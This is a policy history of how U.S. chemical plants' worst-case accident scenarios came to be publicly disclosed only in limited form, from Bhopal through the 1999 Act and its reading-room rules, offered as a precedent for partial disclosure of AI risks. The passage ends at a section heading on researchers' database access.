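# Chemical plant worst-case scenarios and federal reading rooms: a precedent for partial disclosure of AI risks

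## What chemical plants had to report about their worst accidents

Chemical plants in the United States that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances must work out how far the harm could spread if their biggest tank or pipe failed, and file the result with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 2000 anyone has been able to read these worst-case scenarios, but mostly on paper, in federal reading rooms, and for no more than ten plants a month. Governments and AI developers now face a similar choice about how much to tell the public about the dangers of AI systems, and so far they too disclose only in part. Of the twelve developers that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares, three commit to continuing public disclosure of their risk assessments. California will start reporting on serious AI incidents in 2027, though according to CalMatters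 (2025) the state will anonymise the report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that general details about AI risks can be public without undermining security, and the chemical rules are one long-running attempt to deal with the specific details.

### Bhopal and the 1986 law

In December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant at Bhopal in India. The release killed more than 2,000 people and injured 170,000, and thousands more died later, according to *Chemical Safety in Your Community* (1999), a guide that the nonprofit National Safety Council wrote under an agreement with EPA. EPA and the Department of Justice gave a higher count of the injured, in the hundreds of thousands, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000). Months after Bhopal, the same chemical escaped from a plant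 in Institute, West Virginia, and more than 100 residents went to hospital.

Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which required plants to tell people what chemicals they had but did not limit what they could store. Each governor appoints a state commission, with local emergency planning committees under it. There were about 3,200 of these committees by 2000. Their members include elected officials, police, firefighters, health workers, community groups and plant owners, who draw up plans for a chemical emergency. The law also provides for members from the news media, but few journalists join, because they see a conflict of interest.

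Sites that hold more than set amounts of hazardous chemicals send the committees an inventory. Nobody seems to have had a firm count of these sites. EPA and the Department of Justice put the number at about 560,000, and the National Safety Council put it at about 868,000. According to EPA's *Communication with the Public*, a chapter of its guidance for plant managers, residents can learn from the inventories the name of each chemical, the maximum and average daily amounts, the type of storage and the precise location on the site.

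The same Act created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database in which plants report the toxic chemicals they release in routine operation. It started in 1987, and researchers have since studied extensively whether it led companies to pollute less. But neither data on routine emissions nor a list of stored chemicals shows how far a toxic cloud would travel if a tank burst. Someone with technical training could estimate that distance from public data and published models, but EPA and the Department of Justice thought the general public was unlikely to try.

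### Section 112(r) and the 1996 rule

Congress went further in 1990, when it added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act. It gave industrial sites with extremely hazardous chemicals a general duty to handle them safely, and told EPA to set up an accident-prevention programme for the riskiest sites. Those sites would have to submit plans that included hypothetical worst-case releases, and the plans were to be available to the public.

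EPA took six years to turn this into working rules. It published the list of regulated chemicals in 1994. In June 1996, after five public hearings and more than a thousand written comments, it issued *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), the rule behind what is now the Risk Management Program. Plants had until June 21, 1999, to comply.

The rule covers a site if any one process there holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. In 1999 the list had 140 entries, 77 of them acutely toxic and 63 flammable, including chlorine, ammonia and propane. "Chemical plant" is a loose term for these sites, which include refineries, chemical manufacturers, waterworks, cold stores that use ammonia for refrigeration, fertiliser warehouses, paper mills and military installations. The rule does not cover chemicals in transit or explosives.

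Before the deadline, the National Safety Council estimated that 66,000 sites would be affected. By April 2000, about 15,000 had filed. Propane accounts for some of the difference. Its distributors and users made up 44 percent of the estimate, but a court had suspended the rule for sites that used propane in a process, and both Congress and EPA were considering relief for them. Even without any propane sites, the estimate would have been about 37,000. Either it was far too high, or many sites got below the thresholds or failed to file.

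EPA scaled the duties to the danger, in three tiers:

- Program 1 has the lightest duties. A process qualifies if it has had no accident with consequences beyond the site in the past five years and if no homes, schools or other public places lie within its worst-case distance.
- Program 2 takes every process that fits neither of the other tiers. It carries a streamlined set of prevention duties, such as a hazard review, operating procedures, training and maintenance.
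- Program 3 has the fullest duties. It applies to nine named industries, including refineries, pulp mills and chlorine makers, and to processes already under the federal workplace-safety standard for highly hazardous chemicals, unless they qualify for Program 1.

So the worst-case calculation already has a use before any resident reads it. It helps decide how much regulation a process gets.

Each plant files a risk management plan, which it must revise at least every five years. The plan summarises the plant's hazards, its accidents over the past five years, its prevention measures and its emergency arrangements. It has an executive summary and nine sections, which consist almost entirely of tick boxes, yes-or-no answers and numbers. This format suits a database but leaves little room for detailed description.

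Section 2 gives the worst-case scenario for toxic chemicals, and section 3 gives alternative, more likely accidents. Sections 4 and 5 do the same for flammable chemicals. For each scenario, the plant enters the chemical, the kind of release (such as a pipe leak), the quantity, the model it used and the distance the harm would reach. It estimates how many people live within that distance and notes any schools, recreation areas, parks or wildlife refuges there. It also states which safety features it took into account, and may attach a map.

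The law calls these four sections, together with EPA's database of them, offsite consequence analysis (OCA) information. The definition excludes the executive summary, even though the summary includes a brief prose description of what an accident could do outside the plant.

### How a plant calculates its worst case

EPA's *Offsite Consequences Analysis* (2013) defines a worst-case release as the release of the largest quantity of a regulated substance from a failed vessel or process line that gives the greatest distance to an "endpoint". The endpoint marks the outer edge of serious harm. The National Safety Council's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999) explains how EPA set it. For a toxic gas, it is a concentration that most people could breathe for an hour without irreversible injury or symptoms that would stop them from escaping. For a flammable substance, it is a blast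 wave strong enough to break windows (one pound per square inch) or, in alternative scenarios, heat intense enough to blister skin.

The procedure is simple in outline. The plant finds the vessel or pipe whose failure would carry harm furthest and assumes that the contents escape. It puts the amount, the chemical's properties and the weather into a computer model of how gas spreads through air, or looks up the answer in EPA's tables. The result is the distance at which the cloud thins to the endpoint concentration. EPA prescribes most of the inputs for the worst case and leaves the plant much more freedom in the alternative scenario, as the National Safety Council sets out:

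| Assumption | Worst-case scenario | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The largest amount in a single vessel or pipe escapes | The plant picks a likelier accident, from its own history or its hazard review |
| Speed of a toxic gas release | Everything escapes in ten minutes | Depends on the accident |
| Height of release | Ground level | Depends on the accident |
| Wind and air | 3.4 miles per hour, very stable air | 6.7 miles per hour with less stable air, or typical local conditions |
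| Outdoor temperature | Highest daily maximum of the past three years | Typical for the site |
| Passive barriers, such as dikes and walls | Count if they would survive the accident | Count if they would survive the accident |
| Active safeguards, such as shut-off valves and sprinklers | Fail | Count if they would survive the accident |
| Distance | The greatest offsite distance, up to 25 miles | Beyond the fence, if any such accident could reach that far |

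Slow wind and stable air make a release more dangerous because the gas hardly mixes with the surrounding air and the cloud stays large and concentrated as it drifts. A plant may assume milder weather only if its records show that the prescribed conditions never occurred in the previous three years.

The barriers matter more than the table shows. For a gas kept liquid by refrigeration, EPA requires the plant to assume that the whole amount becomes gas within ten minutes if nothing would contain the spill or if the pool would be no more than a centimetre deep. If a dike would hold a deeper pool, the plant can treat the spill as a liquid instead, but must calculate how fast it evaporates from the surface. Administrative controls count too, so a plant with a firm limit on how full a tank may be can use that limit instead of the tank's capacity.

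The official "worst case" also covers only one vessel, which is narrower than the term suggests. When two tanks share a pipe with a closed valve, EPA's *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated* tells plants to count only the larger quantity. A warehouse full of 55-gallon drums reports the loss of one drum, although a fire could open many. EPA acknowledges in its guidance that such a plant could have an accident more severe than its official worst case, and tells managers to discuss that possibility frankly if anyone asks. It chose the single largest vessel because a uniform scenario, even if less realistic, gave it a common basis for comparing plants across the country.

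Plants must prepare an alternative scenario, which is meant to be realistic, for every process in Programs 2 and 3. It is more useful to emergency planners than the worst-case scenario because it describes the sort of accident they may have to deal with. Alternative scenarios are harder to compare between plants because each plant chooses its own.

### What the circle means and what it leaves out

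Nobody can know in advance which way the wind will blow during an accident, so the plant draws a circle, called the vulnerable zone, around the point of release. The circle's radius is the distance to the endpoint.

A hypothetical plant might have one large tank of toxic gas and a worst-case distance of 3 miles. A circle with that radius covers about 28 square miles (π × 3²). If 1,000 people live on each square mile, the plant will report about 28,000 residents inside the zone in its plan. The same plant's alternative scenario, with a smaller leak, ordinary weather and working shut-off valves, might reach half a mile. That circle would cover about 0.8 square miles and contain about 800 people.

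The 28,000 is the number of people in the circle, not a forecast of casualties. A toxic cloud generally moves downwind, so only people on that side of the plant would be at risk. If the cloud spread over a 30-degree slice, one twelfth of the circle, it would pass over about 2,400 of the 28,000. Many of those people would escape serious harm, because the gas thins with distance and some would be exposed only briefly. EPA says that people within about half a mile of a plant generally face the greatest danger in a large accident, and in this example they are fewer than 3 percent of the people in the circle. A blast from an explosion travels in all directions, so everyone in the circle would feel it, but most would probably escape injury. EPA warns managers against calling the worst-case distance a "public danger zone".

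The figure can also be too low. A river valley can channel a heavy gas much further than the models predict for flat ground. The population estimate also counts only residents, so it leaves out people who work or shop inside the circle but live elsewhere.

The distance also depends on the model used to calculate it. According to EPA, results from different models readily differ by a factor of two, and in some situations by a factor of ten. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the population figure varies even more. If a second model put the invented plant's distance at 6 miles for the same tank and gas, the circle would hold about 113,000 people; at 1.5 miles it would hold about 7,000. EPA's lookup tables tend to overestimate distances, and beyond about six miles all predictions for toxic gas become especially uncertain. A reader comparing two plants should check that both used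 the same method, which each plan records.

The scenario also doesn't include a probability. The National Safety Council makes the usual distinction between a hazard, which is something that can cause harm, and risk, which is how likely the harm is. The 1996 rule requires an analysis of hazards only. EPA tells managers that they generally cannot put an accurate number on the likelihood of either scenario, because data on equipment failure and human error are seldom available and every plant is different. It does say that the worst case is very unlikely, since large vessels rarely fail catastrophically and the failure would have to coincide with the worst weather.

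The circle alone therefore can't show how safely a company runs its plant. A well-run plant and a neglected one will have much the same worst-case distance if they keep the same amount of the same chemical in the same kind of tank. To tell them apart, a resident needs the rest of the plan, which includes the plant's accident history and prevention measures.

### Why EPA wanted residents to know

EPA's reason for publishing such a figure, given in the 1996 rule, was that regulatory requirements, by themselves, "will not guarantee safety". EPA expected that officials and residents who understood the hazards near them would raise them with the plant, and that the plant would then reduce the danger. It had taken the same view in carrying out the 1986 Act. The prevention duties also set goals and leave the means largely to the plant, partly because, as EPA and the Department of Justice later explained,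 EPA expected public access to the plans to help make sure that plants took all reasonable steps.

In its guidance for managers, EPA tells them to expect questions such as why the plant needs to store so much of a chemical and whether it needs the chemical at all. If they have never considered a smaller stock or a safer substitute, EPA tells them to consider these options while preparing the programme. It adds that many companies have cited public safety as a reason for such changes, but gives no count.

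EPA's definition of the worst case affects which improvements residents can see. Better training, alarms and automatic valves don't change the worst-case circle, because the calculation assumes that active safeguards fail. A smaller tank, a less dangerous chemical or a solid dike can shrink it. Public attention to the circle therefore pushes companies to have less to release, which is arguably the most dependable kind of safety. It can also reward weaker measures, such as moving the stock from one big tank into four small ones, which shrinks the circle even though the plant holds the same total amount.

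Tim Gablehouse, of the local emergency planning committee in Jefferson County, Colorado, told the National Safety Council that the worst-case scenario should not be the focus of public discussion and should lead people on to emergency response and prevention. The Council warned that describing the danger only through worst cases could mislead people and alarm them needlessly. But it also said the scenario was meant to make people aware of hazards and motivate companies to reduce them, and a dull number would probably not serve either purpose.

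A resident who learns that 28,000 people live in a waterworks' vulnerable zone can't tell from that figure whether it is normal or whether a similar waterworks elsewhere manages with a far smaller zone. Finding out requires comparing many plants' plans. EPA expected that plants would file electronically, that anyone interested could read the data electronically, and that users would build their own databases to compare sites across the country.

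## The dispute over putting the scenarios on the Internet, 1996 to 1999

For about two years, EPA planned to make those comparisons possible through an online database that included the worst-case scenarios. The FBI objected, and in late 1998 EPA agreed to keep the scenarios off its website. Congress then spent the first half of 1999 debating the copies that anyone could still request.

### EPA's plan for a public database

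EPA wanted electronic plans because its experience with the 1986 Act suggested that electronic filing would improve the data and let state and local officials spend their time using the information instead of managing paper. In October 1996 one of EPA's advisory subcommittees formed a workgroup of 35 people from government, industry and public-interest groups to recommend how the system should work. The workgroup reported in June 1997. All its members wanted most of each plan on the Internet without restriction, but they disagreed about the OCA information, the four sections that hold the scenarios. They agreed that a professional terrorist could get this kind of data with or without the Internet, and campaigners later quoted that statement against the chemical industry.

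Terrorism had come up at the parent subcommittee's first meeting, in September 1996, according to a timeline given to the U.S. House of Representatives by Arthur Burk, a subcommittee member and safety specialist at the chemical company DuPont. EPA eventually paid for a security study. In December 1997 one of the contractors, Aegis Research Corporation, reported that distributing the scenarios on the Internet or on CD-ROM would make the risk of terrorism 3.5 to 7 times as high as with paper copies held locally.

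This estimate was widely cited because nobody else had put a number on the security risk, but it is weak evidence because it multiplies a baseline that nobody knew. If the yearly chance of a serious attack on a chemical plant was 1 in 1,000 with paper copies, seven times that is still under 1 percent. If it was 1 in 20, the same multiplier gives about 1 in 3, which would call for a very different policy. Ron Klink, the senior Democrat on the House oversight subcommittee, complained that the study had taken a month, borrowed its criteria from military organisations and had only one genuine terrorist plot to work from. A volunteer firefighters' representative cited the finding to Congress as a flat sevenfold increase instead of a range, and misidentified the client as the Chemical Manufacturers Association.

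The advisory subcommittee heard about the study but still decided, in February 1998, to put the scenarios online with "speed bumps", features that would slow a search or make access more awkward.

### The FBI's objection

Robert Burnham, who headed the FBI's domestic terrorism section, dated the bureau's involvement to a meeting at EPA on December 14, 1997, six months after the workgroup had reported (Burnham, 1999, *Potential Effects of Electronic Dissemination of Chemical "Worst Case Senarios" Data*). The FBI staff at the meeting had never come across the law that required the plans. Burk thought EPA should have brought in the security agencies much earlier, but otherwise praised its consultation.

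In October 1998 the FBI set out its case in a letter to Tom Bliley, the Republican chairman of the House Commerce Committee. *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios* (1999), the House Committee on Commerce's record of a hearing the following February, reprints the letter. The FBI worried that someone could use the plans to choose a target, searching by address or zip code and comparing plants by the harm a release might do, from anywhere in the world and without leaving a record. It did not claim in the letter that the plans explained how to attack a plant.

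The letter also called the population figure "the number of potential casualties", which is wrong because a toxic cloud would pass over only a slice of the circle. But the mistake doesn't weaken the argument much, since an attacker could easily make it too.

The FBI was willing to have everything in each plan except the scenarios put online. For the scenarios, it proposed a closed computer network for state and local governments and a national disc, with the plants' names removed, for researchers. It said the speed bumps would not protect anything.

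Industry wanted EPA to hold back slightly more. Burk asked it to withhold the quantity of each chemical on site, which appears in a plan's registration section as well as in the scenarios. Anyone with the quantities could work out the distance and the population using a free EPA computer program that models how a gas cloud spreads. The FBI reported the same concern to Congress in December 1998. The point was technically fair, but making it meant conceding much of what campaigners had been saying, that people could rebuild the scenarios from information nobody had planned to hide.

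On November 6, 1998, EPA announced that it would post everything except the OCA information. The quantities stayed in the public part.

### The gap that FOIA left

EPA's decision covered only its own website. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request federal records, and in 1996 Congress had told agencies to supply a record in whatever format the requester wants, if they can readily reproduce it that way. In January 1999 Morton Rosenberg, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, confirmed to Bliley that this applied to electronic records. A campaign group could therefore ask for the whole national database on disc and put it online itself, as environmental groups had told EPA they would. The FBI thought the law might require EPA to post the database once two people had asked for it.

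As a workaround, EPA planned to call each requester and ask whether a version without the plants' names would be enough. It was also looking into a disc that nobody could copy, though the software for one was still in development. Neither idea gave EPA a legal ground for refusing someone who insisted, and Department of Justice lawyers were still studying whether any such ground existed.

Timothy Fields, the acting head of the EPA office that ran the Risk Management Program, told Congress that EPA would know within six months whether its approach was working. Michael Bilirakis, the Republican chairman of the House health and environment subcommittee, replied, "You don't have 6 months, really." Plants had to file by June 21.

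### The hearing of February 10, 1999

Bilirakis's subcommittee and the oversight subcommittee heard eleven witnesses at a hearing titled "A Roadmap for Terrorists". The day before, Bliley had held a press conference with the widow of a Secret Service agent who died in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and promised a bill. Democrats resented this. Bart Stupak of Michigan, a former police officer, pointed out that the bombed federal building would never have had to file a risk management plan.

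By then most of the witnesses accepted that EPA should not post the scenarios itself. They differed over who else should have them:

| Witness | Who should get the scenarios |
|---|---|
| FBI (Burnham, and Robert Blitzer, who had just retired from the same post) | State and local governments, over a secure network; each community decides how to share them further |
| EPA (Fields) | Officials, over a secure network; residents, from plants or local bodies. No new law for now |
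| Chemical Manufacturers Association (Burk) | Residents, through the plant or the local emergency planning committee |
| International Association of Fire Chiefs (John Eversole) | Local planners, responders and residents; Congress should let EPA restrict other requests |
| National Volunteer Fire Council (James Monihan) | Responders and residents, one site at a time |
| Virginia's emergency services department (Brett Burdick) | Responders, and anyone who files a FOIA request |
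| Jefferson County's local emergency planning committee (Tim Gablehouse) | State and local bodies, in full, with no change to FOIA |
| National Safety Council (Jerry Scannell) | Residents, for their own area; researchers, for the whole country |
| PACE, a union of paper and chemical workers (Paula Littles) | Everyone, in any format they need |
| Working Group on Community Right-to-Know (Paul Orum) | Everyone, for the whole country |

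### The case for holding the scenarios back

The security witnesses cited one real plot. In 1997 four members of the Ku Klux Klan planned to bomb a tank at a Texas refinery as a diversion from a robbery, but the FBI infiltrated the group and stopped them. The only other incident Fields knew of in ten years, involving pipe bombs in Virginia in 1991, turned out to be an insurance fraud. Burnham said the Texas case showed better than any invented example how access to the data could help an attacker, but the plotters picked their target two years before any plant had to file a plan. The case does show that a few people were ready to attack a chemical tank knowing that hundreds might die, which mattered because Klink had said his staff could find no evidence that terrorists anywhere had targeted chemical plants.

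Blitzer argued more convincingly that the lack of intelligence about chemical plants was not reassuring, because the FBI had received no warning before the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 or the Oklahoma City bombing. But when Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether much of the information was already on the Internet, he replied, "I really don't know." Her question was arguably the most important of the day, because the case for withholding the database depends on how much it would add to what an attacker could already find. None of the security witnesses had measured that.

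Burk came closest to an answer. The FBI had told the advisory subcommittee that bombings and bomb threats increased after instructions for making bombs appeared online. That is a correlation, and it concerns bomb-making instructions rather than chemical plant scenarios. Burk admitted that there was no evidence of anyone making a threat because of a posted scenario, then added, "but we haven't yet done that either."

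Some of the testimony was wrong about what the scenarios contain. Monihan claimed in a written statement that they describe how to trigger a release. Fields told the U.S. House of Representatives that they do not, and other witnesses noted that the plans leave out tank locations and security measures. Monihan also called a particular cluster of plants a terrorist's dream. Stupak observed that this testimony would soon be on the subcommittees' website, where terrorists could read it.

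The argument for caution doesn't depend on these errors or on the Aegis multiplier. Scannell put it best, partly because he had started on the other side. He expected the information to reach the Internet in some form whatever EPA did, but after listening to the FBI he decided that, for the time being, the government shouldn't knowingly put it there. EPA could review and relax the policy later, but if it posted the database and regretted it, it couldn't get the copies back. He thought the safety benefit came mostly from conversations between a plant and its neighbours, who needed their own area's data and had little use for a national search engine.

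Burdick argued that people who file FOIA requests can't be fully anonymous because they must give at least a return address, which shouldn't trouble an honest resident but might deter a criminal. This argument treats FOIA as a safeguard, while the FBI saw it as the gap in EPA's plan. Once one requester had posted the database online, everyone else could read it anonymously.

Bliley believed that a single attack could be so deadly that even a small increase in risk was unacceptable. This is a respectable position, but it holds only if withholding the data does not make people less safe, and his opponents argued that withholding it would lead to deaths.

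### The case for publishing them

Orum, whose Working Group coordinated the right-to-know work of some 1,500 organisations, began by pointing out that the federal government had recorded nearly a million chemical accidents in ten years, compared with a couple of plots. Klink cited 60,000 releases a year, 8,000 of them serious, with 300 to 400 deaths. Scannell counted 29,000 significant spills and releases in 1998. The speakers were clearly counting different things, and some of the federal databases include oil spills, but by any count accidents were far more common than attacks. Littles listed three accidents in the last three months of 1998 that had killed 20 workers in total.

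The numbers show how large the accident problem was. They don't show that publishing scenarios would shrink it, and for that the witnesses had several pieces of evidence of uneven quality:

- Reported emissions had fallen by about half since the Toxics Release Inventory began. Both Orum and EPA credited publicity for this, although routine emissions are not accidents.
- Scores of waterworks in New Jersey had switched from chlorine to safer alternatives such as bleach. Orum credited a state law on toxic catastrophes, but that law also puts safety duties on plants, so it is hard to say what publicity contributed.
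- A seminar in Cleveland on inherently safer technology drew a handful of companies in 1997 and over 100 in 1998. Orum thought that the coming disclosure explained the jump. The new prevention duties were due to start on the same day, and they might explain it as well.
- California had made similar plans public since about 1990. The Environmental Health Coalition, a San Diego group that read and commented on them, wrote that companies had changed equipment, procedures and training, and that nobody had misused the information.

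The California experience is the most relevant because it involved the same kind of document over most of a decade. But it was a local programme, in which a group reviewed plans from its own county. It supports giving residents their local scenarios, which almost everyone at the hearing already favoured, and provides little evidence on whether to publish a searchable national list.

People who had tried to manage without national data argued for it. Gablehouse's committee in Colorado had to sue one company, near the site of a proposed school, to get basic information about its chemicals. The company finally answered but couldn't describe the risks it posed, so the committee's volunteers worked out possible accidents themselves from government information on the Internet. They also wanted to check whether companies with plants in several states gave the same information in each. Littles's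 local union had persuaded companies to switch to less hazardous chemicals after talking to people in other parts of the country. Scannell gave another reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure by the big chemical firms: members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association accounted for less than 15 percent of the plants under the rule.

Orum's most awkward point for the security side was that if terrorists really might attack chemical plants, keeping the scenarios offline would leave the danger in place, because the chemicals would still be there. He cited a big-city sewage works where a 1982 study had found that a chlorine spill could threaten people many miles away. Another study recommended switching to bleach in 1992, but the works was still receiving chlorine every week in 1999. Orum asked whether the best response was to stop talking about the danger or to replace the chlorine, and said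 that secrecy "invites complacency".

Bilirakis replied that the committee was looking at the Clean Air Act because that was the law within its jurisdiction. This was a weak answer, because Orum had just pointed out that section 112(r) of the same Act already let EPA require safer equipment and operations. Nobody at the hearing explained why EPA shouldn't do so. Besides choosing whether to publish or hide the hazard, the subcommittees could have pressed EPA to reduce it.

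Both sides had some suspicions about motives. Klink suggested in his written statement that the chemical industry might be using the terrorism scare to avoid disclosure yet again. Burk insisted that DuPont wanted residents to have the worst-case scenarios and objected only to the method. He could point to a meeting in the Houston area the previous week, where manufacturers had explained their plans to more than 500 people. Some of EPA's critics did dislike the policy itself. The Federalist Society's *EPA Takes "Right to Know" to an Extreme* (1999), an article in a conservative lawyers' newsletter, compared the agency to a rogue elephant.

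### Campaigners' own scenarios

Fred Upton, who chaired the oversight subcommittee, asked Orum whether his group would post the national database if it obtained it. Orum did not rule it out. He said that newspapers, local committees and companies would all put scenarios on the Internet, and that his group cared more about having national data than about where it appeared. Upton noted that the Working Group had already posted information on about ten DuPont plants.

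Campaigners had gone further, using EPA's method and public data on stored chemicals to calculate worst-case scenarios for about 7,600 manufacturing companies. One newspaper had put maps of worst-case zones on its website in October 1997.

These efforts show that a determined group could produce scenarios without the plants' help, so EPA could not keep the subject off the Internet by staying silent. Gablehouse warned that guesses and inflammatory claims would appear instead, and that his committee would waste its time correcting them. But the campaigners' list was far from a substitute for the official database. It covered only manufacturers, which left out waterworks and cold stores, and it relied on outsiders' estimates. Residents and researchers wanted the official database because it would be broader, more accurate and effortless to use, and the FBI feared it for the same reasons.

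### From 66,000 plants to 15,000

Both camps also overestimated how many plants would file plans, which turned out to be about 15,000. Fields told the hearing to expect nearly 64,000 plans, most other speakers said 66,000, and Route Fifty's *EPA faces Web impasse*, a trade-press report from that spring, gave more than 69,000.

Propane accounts for the largest identifiable part of the shortfall. Besides the court case over the rule, propane dealers had been lobbying Congress. Barbara Cubin, a Republican from Wyoming, said many dealers in her state had told her they feared terrorist attacks if EPA published their plans. Richard Burr of North Carolina complained that EPA should not have included a non-toxic fuel. The law that came out of the dispute gave the dealers what they wanted by exempting flammable substances that a site uses as fuel or sells as fuel at retail.

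Even without propane, the count fell more than 20,000 short of the estimate, and no one seems to have explained the difference. The most likely explanation for much of the gap is that the original estimate was far too high. It seems unlikely that tens of thousands of plants filed late, because the total should then have risen as they caught up, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, was still giving a figure of about 15,000 in 2005.

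### How the bill passed

In February Fields had called legislation premature, but the administration later changed its position, mainly because of FOIA. In March Thomas Susman, an attorney, told a Senate subcommittee that an agency must release a record unless one of the Act's exemptions applies, and that none applied here. Burnham conceded at the same hearing that the plans alone would not be enough to carry out an attack, but said they would add to the bomb-making and surveillance advice already online. EPA's chief information officer, Alvin Pesachowitz, told Route Fifty that terrorists might use the data to select the weakest plants. The scenarios could hardly have helped with that, since they contain no information about guards or fences and assume that active safeguards fail at every plant.

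Rick Blum of OMB Watch, an open-government group, raised a different objection. He said officials were limiting access to unclassified information that was public by law, using criteria Congress had never enacted. A statute would at least give the limits a legal basis, and by April Bliley was considering one. The FBI supported a bill in May. Its *Potential Effects of Electronic Dissemination of Chemical "Worst Case Scenarios" Data* told Congress that the bill satisfied the bureau's concerns about the Internet.

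The June 21 deadline came before the bill was law, so plants submitted their scenarios without knowing who would be able to read them. President Clinton signed the bill on August 5, 1999. The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act temporarily blocked access to the scenarios through FOIA and required the government to study the risks of disclosing them and of withholding them before deciding what the public could see.

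## What the 1999 Act restricted and what it left open

The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) closed the FOIA gap, but at first only for a year. Until August 5, 2000, nobody could use FOIA to get the scenarios or any ranking of plants derived from them. The exemption covered plans that EPA already held, which mattered because the Senate first passed the bill two days after the filing deadline. Both the exemption and the ban on disclosure by officials would have lapsed after the first year if the government had not by then issued a rule on public access.

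So the scenarios would become public if the government did nothing, which put pressure on those who wanted to withhold them. President Clinton delegated the rule to the Attorney General and the head of EPA. The Department of Justice and EPA issued the rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), on August 4, one day before the deadline. The FOIA exemption has had no end date since.

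For the first year, Congress told EPA to release the scenarios to the public without the plants' names or locations. EPA had hoped to persuade FOIA requesters to accept this version.

### Instructions for the rule

Before writing the rule, the government had to assess how much posting the scenarios on the Internet would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and what incentive public disclosure would give plants to reduce the risk of accidents. Only the first question was specific to the Internet, so a government could find both effects large and conclude that the public should have the scenarios on paper, which is roughly what the rule provided.

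The rule had to minimise the likelihood of accidents, the added risk of crime and the likelihood of harm to public health. No rule can minimise all three if wider disclosure prevents accidents but also helps attackers. Congress didn't say how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce another, and left that to the President's judgment.

The Act did set a minimum for public access. The rule had to let anyone read paper copies of the scenarios for a limited number of plants anywhere in the United States. This was closer to Paul Orum's position than to that of the witnesses who would have given residents only their own area's scenarios. The Act doesn't give the number, and the Department of Justice and EPA later chose ten plants a month. The agencies could also allow other public access "as appropriate".

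State and local officials had a right to the scenarios for their own state, and for other states on request, but only for "official use", meaning preventing, planning for or responding to accidental releases. According to EPA's question-and-answer document, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security, and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, official use includes zoning decisions but not giving the scenarios to a private party in a lawsuit.

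### Who must not disclose, and what

The ban on disclosure applies only to covered persons, who include federal, state and local officials, their contractors, volunteer firefighters, members of local emergency planning committees and approved researchers. It therefore binds a reporter who sits on a planning committee but not other reporters, who may publish whatever they find. EPA confirmed that private people and companies may distribute even the restricted sections of a plan if they have them.

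Some people thought this was far too weak. In *Internet, EPA and Terrorism*, an opinion piece for the Washington Times, Logomasini complained that Senator James Inhofe's original bill had been a real attempt to solve the problem until a deal with the administration watered it down. She thought Congress should have stopped anyone from putting the scenarios online. The Act instead makes a full set hard to obtain from the government, but it has no remedy against a private person who assembles one. Journalists later read scenarios in the reading rooms and published lists of the most dangerous plants in their areas, as GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) records, and the Act did not forbid it.

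The ban also leaves covered persons free to share the facts inside the restricted documents. One clause forbids them to disclose OCA information "in any form", but a later clause limits this to passing on the information in the form of a risk management plan or EPA's database. The clauses are consistent because OCA information means only the scenario sections of the plans and EPA's database of them, so "in any form" means on paper or on disc.

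An official may therefore tell a public meeting that a waterworks' worst-case scenario extends 3 miles and covers an area with 28,000 residents, but may not show the page from the plan on an overhead projector. EPA lists this use of a projector as one of its examples of a violation.

Restricting the format of the scenario data addressed the FBI's main fear, which was a national database that someone could search from anywhere. The scenario sections consist of tick boxes and numbers, so anyone with enough copies could rebuild that database quickly. Spoken answers at a meeting in one county are much harder to collect. The restriction makes less sense as a way to keep the facts from attackers, and some people who commented on the draft rule objected that the content creates the risk, whatever its format. When the Department of Justice and EPA wrote the rule, they relied on a House speech by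 John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who had said that the bill was about posting a large database and that officials could still share data on individual plants with their communities. The agencies also deleted "replicate" from their draft so that nobody could argue that a slightly rearranged copy was legal.

Covered persons also may not publish a statewide or national ranking of named plants derived from the scenarios. They may tell residents which plants in their own county are the most dangerous. They may also rank plants across a whole state using other data, even if the figures match those in the scenarios.

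### Fines

A covered person who wilfully breaks the ban commits a crime, but can't go to prison for it. EPA put the maximum fine at $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for an organisation. Each plant counts as a separate offence, but total fines are capped at $1 million per person or organisation in a calendar year. The rule added civil liability under the Clean Air Act.

An individual fined $5,000 a plant reaches the annual limit of $1 million after 200 plants, and an organisation reaches it after 100. Someone who leaked all 15,000 plans at once would therefore face no higher criminal fine than someone who leaked 200. The fine per plant is lowest, at about $67, for a leak of the whole database, which is what the Act's backers worried about most.

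The fines had more effect on people who did not intend to leak anything. Members of several state commissions and local planning committees told the Department of Justice and EPA that they feared prosecution, and some had not requested the scenarios they were entitled to. The two agencies replied that "wilfully" meant knowing the disclosure was unlawful, and wrote into the rule that officials could discuss the facts. But by then the Act had been in force for a year, and some emergency planners had gone without information it was supposed to give them.

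### Other ways for the scenarios to become public

Covered persons could still distribute the executive summaries, which fall outside the definition of OCA information. This left a sizeable gap in the restrictions until 2004, when EPA changed what the summaries had to contain.

A plant can also lift the restriction on its own scenarios by making them public without conditions, after which officials may distribute them too. The plant must tell EPA, which must keep a public list of such plants. One plant had handed out its full plan on paper and diskettes at a committee meeting in October 1999. When a manager asked EPA about this, the agency answered that it counted as unrestricted release. The industry had assured Congress that it wanted neighbours to know the worst case, and the provision let each chemical company act on that assurance.

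The Act also left states some freedom. It overrides state open-records laws that would require officials to release the federal plans, but a state may publish similar data that it collects under its own law. EPA confirmed that a state could put such data online without notifying EPA or the FBI. A state that disagreed with Congress could therefore require its plants to submit the same scenarios, and could then publish them all.

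### Researchers and the read-only database

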